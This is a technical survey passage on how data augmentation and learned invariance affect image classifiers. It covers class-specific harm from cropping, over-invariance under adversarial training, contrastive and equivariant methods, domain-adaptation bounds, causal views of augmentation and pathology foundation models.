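To find out why classes differ, Balestriero and his co-authors gave cropped pictures to six pretrained networks. On average the networks recognised the crops well until less than about 30% of the picture remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The same cropping therefore mislabels many more copies in some classes than in others. The researchers also prove that if some copies no longer match their labels, a network that fits all of them perfectly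 must be wrong about the true classes. If a crop from a picture labelled "academic gown" shows only the square cap, a network with no training error must classify that crop as a gown.

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping had harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell at about the same pace as before. They concluded that cropping most of the classes was enough to bias the network against the rest.

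### How much of the harm was in the labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of this harm came from the way ImageNet scores answers. Each ImageNet photograph has one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two class names that mean nearly the same thing. For instance, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and stronger cropping mainly shifted the network's predictions from one to the other. The researchers therefore rescored the networks with ReaL, a later set of labels that lists every answer people judged plausible for a picture.

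With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy compared with their best cropping strength. With the new labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. The 50 classes hurt most lost about 5 points on average under the old labels and 1 point under the new ones. Accuracy on barn spiders, the main example of harm, fell from 63% to 47% in these runs under the original labels, but under the new labels the strongest cropping gave the best result for that class.

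Some of the harm was real, however. The group examined the most affected non-animal classes, where labels are less noisy, and sorted the mistakes that cropping made worse. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and its cap, and 16% were between classes that people can hardly tell apart either. The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, and are the most worrying because ambiguous labels can't explain them.

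This analysis also explains why exempting the affected classes didn't help. Accuracy on wheels falls because crops of cars, labelled "car", look like wheels. Leaving the wheel pictures whole doesn't remove those crops, so the program has to crop the cars less. Kirichenko's group looked for classes that the model wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger, and for each one chose the cropping strength that minimized its total number of mistakes. The table compares this policy with the alternatives for a ResNet-50.

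| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that cropping hurts | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong guesses | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The adjusted policy gave the affected classes nearly half the accuracy gain they would have had from mild cropping, and it lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. But it requires first training networks at several augmentation strengths to find out which classes the misclassified images are assigned to.

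Later work found uneven effects across classes outside ImageNet too. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of the height and width, and was close to zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals rose until crops removed 36%, peaking at 99.4%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports uneven effects for augmentations that combine two pictures. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a training method, based on a two-player game, that reduced the extra gap augmentation creates between classes.

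### When the true class changes and the answer does not

Some methods train networks to ignore changes far more strictly than ordinary training does, as a defence against adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would give the same answer, but the network's answer changes. One such defence, adversarial training, is a form of augmentation that searches for the most harmful small change to each training picture and trains on the result with the original label.

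Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the opposite mistake, in which a small change alters the true class but not the network's answer. They used MNIST digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4. For each test digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the closest one, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and untouched digits.

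People judged that the program had changed the class of 37% of its digits and that the hand edits had changed the class of 88%. The researchers then tested a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it would still give the correct answer after any change within this limit. The proof was sound, but it assumed that such changes never alter the correct answer. The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's digits. Its label matched people's judgement on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the hand-edited ones.

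Other networks showed the same trade-off. On digits whose class the program had changed, an ordinary ResNet-18 matched people's labels 51% of the time, and one of the most strongly defended networks matched them 8% of the time. Networks trained to resist larger changes generally matched people's labels less often.

The limit is hard to set correctly because pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. In an example from Tramèr's group, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total distance as adding faint noise to the whole picture. A network that ignores every change of that size therefore misses the pineapple, and making it sensitive enough to detect the pineapple may also make it respond to the noise. The group proves that building a distance measure without this defect is as hard as solving the classification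 task, because with such a measure a program could classify any picture by copying the label of its nearest example.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test digits contain the same convenient clues as the training digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but a fairly good one in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect it. Augmentation can remove such clues when it varies something that doesn't matter. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

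Networks can become too invariant without this special training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing the network's internal activity. They attributed this partly to the standard classification loss.

### Erasing what a later task needs

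The harm from an augmentation can carry over to a new task when people reuse a representation. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on a version of iNaturalist with 10,000 classes. Adding random crops during ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%, even though the iNaturalist images and the classifier were the same.

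The risk of losing information the task needs is greater when training without labels, because the augmentations alone determine what the network should ignore. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* using MoCo, a contrastive method that resembles SimCLR but keeps its negatives in a queue from earlier batches. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes with and without random quarter-turns. They then used one linear probe to classify the object in a photograph and another to identify which of four angles the photograph had been turned to.

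| Training | Angle (chance is 25%) | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views turned by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Separate subspace for rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Rotation augmentation made the angle much harder to recover but hardly affected object recognition, so a test on objects alone would have missed most of the loss. SimCLR's projection head, which is discarded after training, absorbs some of the invariance, but MoCo also has such a head and the angle was still harder to recover. The guarantees of Dubois and colleagues don't apply to predicting the angle, because they cover only tasks whose answer the augmentations leave unchanged.

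No set of augmentations was best for every test. In versions of MoCo modified by Xiao's group, adding rotation raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on photographs of objects in unusual positions, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures. Randomising texture helped more on the damaged pictures, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points, than on the unusual positions, where it rose by 0.9.

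### A separate subspace for each augmentation

The last row of the table comes from leave-one-out contrastive learning, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose. The network has several output spaces instead of a single one where all views of a picture must match. One space is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is invariant to all but one.

With rotation and colour distortion, the program makes four views of a photograph. It might turn the starting view by 90 degrees and tint it red. The other three are

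- a view with a new angle and a new tint, such as 180 degrees and blue,
- a view with the same angle and a new tint, such as 90 degrees and green,
- a view with a new angle and the same tint, such as 270 degrees and red.

In the general space, the starting view has to match the view with a new angle and a new tint. In the rotation space, it has to match only the view with the same angle, and the other two count as negatives even though they show the same photograph. The network can succeed there only if the representation records the angle. The colour space works the same way for tint. All the spaces share one encoder, so its output has to contain the information required for each of them.

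A later classifier can use either the encoder's output or the joined outputs of all the spaces, and its training determines which features it relies on. On iNaturalist pictures of 1,010 species, the joined version reached 46.1%, against 36.2% for ordinary MoCo. Most of that gain does not come from separating the spaces. When Xiao's group gave MoCo the same three augmentations and several output heads, it reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for their own method. On flowers with five labelled pictures per class, the two scored 70.0% and 71.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit is clearest for tasks like recognising the angle, where ordinary contrastive training removes the information the task needs.

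### Predicting the transformation

In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict some transformations instead of ignoring them. They first trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with crops as the only augmentation. They then added one transformation at a time, training the network either to ignore it or to identify it.

Training the network to ignore left-right mirroring and conversion to grey gave better representations, but for quarter-turns, upside-down flips, colour inversion, levels of blur and a jigsaw of four shuffled tiles, training it to predict the transformation worked better. When ignoring a transformation did harm, predicting it usually helped, so dropping a harmful augmentation can waste a useful training signal.

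Their method keeps SimCLR's loss and adds a second one,

L = L_match + λ × L_predict,

where L_predict measures how badly a small extra network guesses the angle of a turned crop, and λ sets the weight of that guess. On CIFAR-10 the best weight was 0.4. The encoder still has to ignore cropping and colour distortion, but its representation has to contain the angle. The researchers call this equivariant learning, although the loss only encourages equivariance and does not guarantee it.

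SimCLR with rotation prediction reached 72.5% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for the original SimCLR. The version with rotation prediction also used BYOL's augmentations and a higher temperature, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the added loss.

Predicting the rotation angle works because photographs have a usual way up. To decide that a dog is upside down, a network has to find the dog's legs or head, so it also learns about dogs. Microscope slides have no usual way up, so if they arrive in all four orientations equally often, no network can predict better than chance how far the program turned one, and the prediction loss cannot fall below log 4, or 1.39. Dangovski and colleagues state a similar condition for exact equivariance, that the original dataset should contain only one orientation of each picture. They also describe a variant for data that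 violates this condition.

*Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that equivariant self-supervised learning works particularly well on networks that are equivariant by design.

### Learning how far to turn

With these methods, a person still has to choose the strength of each transformation. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Augerino, which learns the strength from the training data. Augerino applies several random transformations to an input and averages the network's outputs. For rotation, it draws each angle as θ × ε, where ε is a random number between −1 and 1 and θ is the largest allowed angle. Each angle changes smoothly with θ, so training can adjust θ together with the network's weights.

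The training loss alone does not favor a larger θ, because a wider range does not make the training set easier to fit. Augerino therefore adds a small reward for wide ranges. The range grows until it starts to mix up classes, and then the rising loss outweighs the reward.

In the typeface where a 9 is an upside-down 6, if all the training digits are upright, the network can treat every shape within 90 degrees of an upright 6 as a 6 and everything else as a 9. For any θ up to 90 degrees, it then classifies all the rotated copies of a 6 correctly and the loss is zero. At 120 degrees, a quarter of the copies are turned more than 90 degrees, so the network classifies them as 9s. If it averages probabilities over the copies, it gives the right answer a probability of 75%, for a loss of 0.29. With a modest reward for widening the range, θ therefore stops close to 90 degrees, and the network can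 still tell a 6 from a 9.

Augerino finds the right range in simple tests of this kind. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) repeats one in which rotations of up to 45 degrees do not affect the label. Both Augerino and the paper's own method, AugNet, recovered that angle. The choice of reward matters, though, because AugNet failed to find the angle when it used Augerino's reward instead of its own.

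Bouchacourt and colleagues found that Augerino struggled to discover useful combinations of transformations on the real photographs in ImageNet. It also learns one range for all inputs, although classes tolerate different ranges, as the cropping experiments showed. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) addresses this with a method that learns a separate range for each class. But this method can still learn only from what the training labels distinguish. If the labels depend on the type of flower and not its colour, widening the range of colours doesn't increase the training loss, and the learned range erases colour information that a later task may need.

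### Using records to decide what to keep

Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, instead take the information from the records that usually come with scientific pictures, such as the date, place or type of equipment. Their method, FINO, adapts a pretrained DINOv3 network to a new field without labels for the task. It keeps DINO's matching of augmented views and adds a loss for each chosen item in the records, which trains the network either to preserve that information or to remove it.

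To preserve a field with separate values, such as the antibody used to stain a cell, the program keeps a running average of the representations for each value. The loss falls when a picture's representation lies closer to the average for its own antibody than to the others. To remove a field, the program computes the same kind of loss but reverses the direction of the adjustment that reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the field harder to recover. For fields with continuous values, the program trains a small network to predict the value. This network is always trained to predict accurately, even when the encoder is trained to remove the field, so the encoder has to remove information that a good predictor could use.

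The researchers chose different fields for each kind of picture. For stained cells they preserved the antibody, which determines what the picture shows, and for chest X-rays they preserved the position from which the technician took the picture. For satellite photographs they preserved the region and suppressed the year, and for wildlife cameras they suppressed the time of day. No simple program can make a satellite photograph look as if it were taken in a different year, so ordinary augmentation could not have taught the network to ignore the year.

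The table compares FINO with other uses of the same network. Higher scores are better, but each row uses a different measure, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Pictures | Unadapted DINOv3 | Fine-tuned with labels | Adapted without records | FINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained cells | 42.2 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 51.4 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| Satellite photographs, worst group | 45.0 | 40.5 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
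| Chest X-rays | 75.9 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Adaptation without the records produced most of the improvement on cells and X-rays, and the records added about one point. The records mattered more for wildlife and satellite pictures. The adapted network also needed few labels. With 1% of the cell labels, about 940 pictures, Gardès and colleagues scored 50.9 with FINO and 29.3 by fine-tuning with labels.

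It is less clear how much depends on choosing correctly between preserving and removing. When the researchers preserved every available field, the scores for cells and wildlife were almost the same as with their chosen fields. For satellite photographs, which had 13 overlapping fields, the score fell from 53.3 back to 48.4, erasing the gain. The researchers made the choice partly from prior knowledge and partly by comparing scores on held-out labelled pictures, so it also used some labels.

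They also tested 15 fields separately, preserving and then removing each one. For most fields, at least one of the two helped, and for some, both did. Preserving and removing the type of cell in the stained pictures both did harm, because cell type is entangled with the antibody. Removing it also removes some of the information the network needs about the antibody, and preserving it ties the representation to cell types that may not appear in later pictures.

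## What happens when the link between features and labels changes?

A transformation can be harmless in training and still leave a network unprepared for later changes in the data. Suppose a university hospital trains a network to detect cancer in microscope slides of tissue. Technicians dye the tissue before scanning it, and the shade varies, so the training program recolours each slide at random. The labels stay correct because the shade has nothing to do with the disease. A small local hospital then starts using the network.

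The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the differences that a network may meet into three kinds:

- Covariate shift means that the inputs look different but have the same meaning. The local hospital uses another dye, so its slides are pinker, but a pathologist would give each one the same diagnosis.
- Label shift means that the classes occur in different proportions. Half of the university hospital's slides show cancer, but only one in ten of the local hospital's do.
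- Concept shift means that the same features come to mean a different label. Pathologists adopt a new guideline, and a borderline growth that used to count as cancer now counts as benign.

If x is the slide and y is the diagnosis, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y), and concept shift changes p(y|x).

Random recolouring prepares the network for covariate shift if the random shades include something close to the new dye, much as blurred training copies helped Geiping's networks with damaged pictures. It doesn't help with label shift, because every copy keeps its original's label, so half of the training slides still show cancer. Suppose the network relies on crowded cell nuclei, which appear in 80% of cancerous slides and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. At the university hospital, a slide with crowded nuclei has an 80% chance of showing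 cancer. At the local hospital, 8% of all slides are cancerous with crowded nuclei and 18% are healthy with crowded nuclei, so the chance is 8/26, or 31%, and the best answer for the same slide becomes "healthy".

The local hospital can correct this without new diagnoses. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that several methods correct label shift using only unlabelled data from the new site. In the example, the network flags 26% of the local slides. If a share p of the patients is ill, the network should flag 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of the slides, which equals 0.26 when p is 0.1. The hospital can then recompute the probabilities using this estimate. The calculation works only if cancer looks the same at both hospitals.

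Unlabelled slides cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove that if two labelling rules are equally likely and the pictures have the same distribution under both, no test on unlabelled pictures can identify the current rule more often than a coin toss would. Augmentation doesn't help either, because every recoloured copy of a borderline slide keeps its outdated label.

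### Identical representations guarantee errors

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from one domain, such as a hospital, and unlabelled examples from another. One popular approach trains an encoder to give representations from both domains the same distribution. DANN does this by training a second network to predict from each representation which hospital the slide came from, while training the encoder to make that hard to predict. FINO's encoder was trained in much the same way to make a field in the records hard to predict.

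*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that successfully learning a representation that is invariant across domains, such as hospitals, can make errors unavoidable. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives the sharpest version of the argument, comparing groups of people instead.

If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients in each. Call this share q. Half of the university hospital's patients are ill, so a classifier that flags 30% of them misses at least 20%, and one that flags 60% raises at least 10% false alarms. The error rate there is therefore at least |0.5 − q|, and by the same reasoning it is at least |0.1 − q| at the local hospital. Together,

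error at university hospital + error at local hospital ≥ |0.5 − q| + |0.1 − q| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that is perfect at the university hospital flags 50% of patients at both hospitals, so at least 40% of the local hospital's patients are healthy people who get a false alarm. Flagging 30% instead gives an error rate of at least 20% at each hospital. More data or a better classifier cannot lower these minimums, because they depend only on the share of patients who are ill at each hospital. A classifier that worked directly from the slides might make no mistakes at either hospital.

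The bound of Zhao and colleagues uses a different measure of distance. For these two hospitals it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 0.07, but it applies even when the distributions of the representations are similar rather than identical. Zhao and colleagues tested what the bound implies by training DANN on three collections of digits in which the ten classes occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original training data kept rising. We would expect this pattern from the bound, although ordinary overfitting to the original collection could produce a similar one.

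A network that represents each slide identically in purple and in pink still produces more "ill" representations at the university hospital, because more ill patients go there. The bound applies when training erases that difference too, so invariance to the dye alone does not cause the problem. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes more generally that when class proportions differ, better alignment increases the total error. The alternative is to match the distributions within each class, so that ill patients look alike at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients.

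According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), removing group information both overall and within each class leaves no predictive signal when the class proportions differ between groups. To check this for the two hospitals, suppose that a feature appears in a share a of ill patients and a share b of healthy ones at both places. It then appears in 0.5a + 0.5b of the university hospital's patients and 0.1a + 0.9b of the local hospital's. These shares are equal only if a = b, which makes the feature useless for diagnosis.

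### Alignment can reverse the labels

Alignment can be unsafe even when the proportion of ill patients is the same at both hospitals. Zhao and colleagues construct an example, adapted here to the two hospitals, in which half the patients at each are ill. Each slide is reduced to one number. At the university hospital the numbers lie between −1 and 0, and patients above −0.5 are ill. At the local hospital they lie between 1 and 2, and patients below 1.5 are ill. The rule "ill if between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every patient correctly.

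Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the university hospital's numbers and subtracts 1 from the local hospital's. Both sets then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the alignment has created a concept shift that the original numbers did not have, because 0.8 now means "ill" at the university hospital and "healthy" at the local one. Any classifier that is right about a number at one hospital is wrong about it at the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

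They also prove an upper limit on the error at the new site:

error at new site ≤ error at old site + distance between the distributions + disagreement between the labelling rules.

Under covariate shift the last term is zero, so matching the distributions while keeping error low on the old site is a sound strategy. Otherwise, a network can shrink the first two terms while the last one grows, and nobody would detect the increase without labels from the new site.

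### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Whether a network should ignore a feature depends on what causes the feature. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes this with a causal model. In the slide example, the hospital causes some features, such as colour, and the disease causes others, such as cell shape. A hidden common cause may link hospital and disease, for example because doctors send suspected cancers to the university hospital, which uses a purple dye. Purple then predicts cancer in the two hospitals' combined records, so a network trained on them will use it.

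An intervention would break this link. Technicians could pick a dye at random for every patient, so that colour no longer depended on where the patient went. Random recolouring on a computer imitates that experiment without any laboratory work. The imitation is exact if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Here h_d stands for the features the hospital causes, h_y for those the disease causes, f for the process that turns both into a picture, and do(h_d) for setting the hospital's features at random. Recolouring the finished slide must give the same result as using a random dye from the start.

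The transformation should change every feature the hospital causes and none that the disease causes, so somebody has to know which are which. Ilse and colleagues ran a simulation with five features caused by the place and five caused by the label. A model trained with noise added to all five place features did as well as one that used only the label features. Adding noise to label features raised the error, but the model still beat one trained without augmentation as long as the noise covered at least three of the place features.

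Another test of the idea used coloured digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a network that used only shape could not exceed 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network without augmentation got 17.1% of the test digits right. With random changes of hue and position as augmentation, it got 74.1%.

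Augmentation still helped in this experiment when the link between colour and label was reversed, because the link between shape and label stayed the same. Augmentation can protect a network from a changed link by making it ignore the unreliable feature, if someone suspects that feature in advance. If the link changes for a feature the network still uses, augmentation cannot teach the network the new link.

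Ilse's group chose the transformations without using any pictures from the test setting. For each of ten candidates, they trained a network to recognise which training set a transformed picture came from, and they kept the candidates that made this hardest. Using all ten at once instead lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 65.4% on the coloured digits, and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A transformation that destroyed the whole picture would do best on this selection test, so the candidates have to be sensible to begin with.

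In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020), Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learning without labels. They assume that content and style vary independently and that later tasks depend only on content, so augmentations act as interventions on style. As in von Kügelgen's theorem, the choice of augmentations determines what counts as content and what counts as style. Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty to the contrastive loss when the network's prediction of which image a view came from changes with the augmentation.

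ReLIC's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 70.3%, one point above SimCLR's. The gain was larger on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in other renditions. ReLIC's error there was 77.4%, compared with 81.7% for SimCLR. A network trained with labels had an error of 63.9%, so the penalty removed only part of the difference between SimCLR and supervised training.

### ArCL: training on the worst pair

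Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, ask whether contrastive learning produces domain-invariant features, meaning features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. They treat each transformation as a separate domain, as if each shade of dye belonged to a different hospital. (The first author, Xuyang Zhao, is not the Han Zhao of the lower bound.)

They prove that a contrastive network does well on new data that resembles its augmented training data, so randomly colouring grey digits should prepare it for red ones. But they also prove that a network can have an arbitrarily small matching loss and still perform very differently in two of the domains, because the loss is an average over random pairs of views.

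Suppose 99% of the random shades give a slide the same representation, while one rare shade moves it by a distance of 1. Only about 2% of random pairs contain the rare shade exactly once, so the average squared distance is about 0.02. Reducing it further would barely improve the training objective, yet slides from a hospital that uses the rare shade get representations far from those the classifier learned from.

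ArCL (augmentation-robust contrastive learning) makes several views of each picture and trains the network on the pair that agrees least, which with four views is one of six. The researchers prove that if the distance between the views in that pair is small, a classifier's error varies little from one transformation to another.

In a test with SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 and linear probes fitted to altered versions of the data, ArCL with six views raised accuracy on randomly cropped pictures from 83.2% to 87.2%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 86.8% to 89.1%, so more than half of the gain has nothing to do with distribution shift. In a larger test, a MoCo network was trained on ImageNet for 100 more passes, with or without ArCL, then used on nine smaller datasets. With four views, average accuracy on those datasets rose from 72.3% to 74.4% with linear probes and from 83.7% to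 86.6% with fine-tuning, while accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 70.6% to 69.4%.

The extra views alone do not explain the improvement, because averaging over all pairs of the same views did about as well as the ordinary method. However, the theory assumes covariate shift, where the link between features and labels stays the same. Making a slide's representation the same in every shade of dye does not help after the guideline for labelling slides changes.

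### Hospital signatures in pretrained networks

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve large networks pretrained on tissue slides with older, ordinary ResNets under eleven realistic changes in appearance. The pretrained networks were consistently more robust, though the medium-sized ones did as well as the largest.

The representations of pathology foundation models still contain information about which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these networks on 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A simple classifier using the representations of one network, Phikon-v2, named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. When a second classifier, which copies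 the labels of the most similar patches, got the cancer type wrong using Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest patches with the wrong cancer type came from the same centre as the patch being classified, compared with 20% expected by chance.

This becomes dangerous when centre and diagnosis are correlated. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell across networks and datasets as the misleading correlation between centre and diagnosis grew stronger. Two networks trained on both text and images, CONCH and KEEP, were notably robust on breast cancer.

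Correcting the colours afterwards does not solve the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 networks in which performance still dropped between centres after the stain was standardised and the representations were adjusted. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that treats scans of the same tissue, made with several scanners and stains, as matching views. In causal terms, these scans come from real interventions on the stain and scanner, which recolouring only simulates.

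Networks pretrained on everyday pictures also differ in how much they depend on context. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes a test on four dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change between training and testing. Trained on one randomly chosen picture per breed, a classifier on DINOv2 reached 68.1% accuracy, one on CLIP 46.2% and one on MoCo v3 31.8%; guessing would give 25%. With so little training data, not all of the errors are due to the backgrounds.

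### What a few new labels can repair

When labels change meaning, people have to supply new information. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies in theory the case where the learner has many unlabelled examples from the new setting and a few labelled ones. Lamaakal and colleagues tested this case on pretrained networks, mainly CLIP, by revising the classes of standard datasets. Some revisions split a class, such as vehicles into cars and trucks, and others merged classes or moved the boundary between them.

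The table lists accuracy separately for pictures whose correct label changed and pictures whose label did not. Each update used four newly labelled pictures per changed class, except the update from text alone, which used no new pictures.

| Update | Label changed | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 94.2% |
| New class descriptions in text only | 65.8% | 92.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 84.7% | 80.1% |
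| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% |

A new description of a class can give the network the new meaning but not the exact new boundary. Fine-tuning teaches the network that boundary but makes it less accurate where its old knowledge was still correct. As the number of labelled pictures per changed class rose from one to 16, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 74.2% to 90.1% on the changed pictures but fell from 84.8% to 74.2% on the others.

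SemReWrite compares the old and new descriptions and uses the few labelled pictures to estimate which inputs the revision affects. It then changes the network's behaviour mainly for those inputs and penalises changes for others. Without the step that locates the affected inputs, accuracy on unaffected pictures fell from 93.4% to 82.2%. The researchers designed both SemReWrite and the benchmark, so the method's lead over others may be smaller on other benchmarks.

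For the hospital, this would mean writing down the new guideline and having a pathologist relabel a handful of borderline slides. If the hospital also changes its scanner that month, the repair works less well. When Lamaakal's group combined revised labels with a change of appearance, such as replacing photographs with sketches, SemReWrite's average accuracy fell from 87.9% to 79.4%, and fine-tuning's fell from 81.2% to 71.5%.

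## Is invariance still needed when there is plenty of data?

A collection of 142 million photographs includes cats in sunlight, in shadow and under yellow lamps. A network might learn from such pictures alone that the colour of the light does not matter, and random colour changes would then add little. Most of the evidence that augmentation is essential comes from training on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, where SimCLR's accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points when crops were its only augmentation.

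### Varied colours without colour invariance

Augmentation has two effects in a joint-embedding method. It makes the training pictures more varied, and it requires the network to give matching outputs for differently altered views. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, separated the two effects by training DINOv2 with four kinds of views:

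- "Original" altered each crop separately, with colour jitter, conversion to grey, blur, mirroring and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels.
- "Shared" drew one set of these changes per picture and applied it to all of that picture's crops.
- "Crop and resize" cut out rectangles of varying size and resized them, with no other changes.
- "Crop" resized the whole picture once and cut out squares of fixed size, so every view had the same zoom.

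All four versions also hid random patches from the student network, as DINOv2 normally does.

The original version might tint one crop of a beach photograph red and another blue, so the network has to ignore the tint to match them. The shared version might tint both crops red on one pass through the data and both blue on the next. The network still trains on red and blue versions of the photograph, but the loss doesn't require it to represent them alike.

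The gap between these two versions therefore measures the benefit of enforcing colour invariance. The gap in linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 1.3 points after training on the usual 1.28 million photographs, 1.0 after training on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million, and 0.4 after training on the 142 million pictures that Meta assembled for DINOv2. The table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on the 142 million pictures. The last column is a score out of 100 for labelling every pixel of a scene.

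| Views | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist) | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 |
| Crop | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 |

Removing every colour change lowered scores by about one point on ImageNet and about two on the other tests. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by artificially enlarging the dataset, and that enforcing invariance matters much less. Geiping and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about training with labels, where flips and crops helped even on a task for which invariance to them was irrelevant.

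### Where the colour changes did harm

The researchers also tested networks trained on the 14 million pictures on six datasets from fields that those pictures do not cover. The network trained with plain crops did better than the original version on five of the six. It judged fire risk from satellite photographs with 60.9% accuracy, against 59.0% for the original. On two of four collections of chest X-rays, it scored 82.5 against 80.0 and 74.2 against 72.5 at detecting disease, on a scale where guessing scores 50. On the other two, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

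The likely reason is the same as for the tulip varieties. An X-ray has no colour, but its brightness and contrast carry information about the tissue, and colour jitter trains the network to ignore both.

Other results fit this explanation less well. On traffic signs, where colour carries meaning, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.1% with plain crops but fell to 76.3% with crop and resize. Neither augmentation changed the colours, so something other than colour must account for much of the difference between them. On company logos, plain crops lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.9%.

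### Limits of the result

SimCLR lost 27.6 points when its colour changes were removed altogether. The closer comparison in DINOv2 is crop and resize, because the shared version, which lost 1.3 points on the small dataset, kept colour changes. Crop and resize reached 78.7% on that dataset, while both versions with colour changes exceeded 80%. DINOv2 therefore depends much less on colour changes than SimCLR did, even without extra data.

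But that 78.7% depends on the training settings. The DINOv2 code has one group of settings for short runs on small datasets and another for long runs on large ones. With the large-run settings, crop and resize reached only 49.6% on the small dataset. Changing just the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments, raised this to 74.2%. Anyone who tried only the large-run settings would have concluded that colour changes were necessary.

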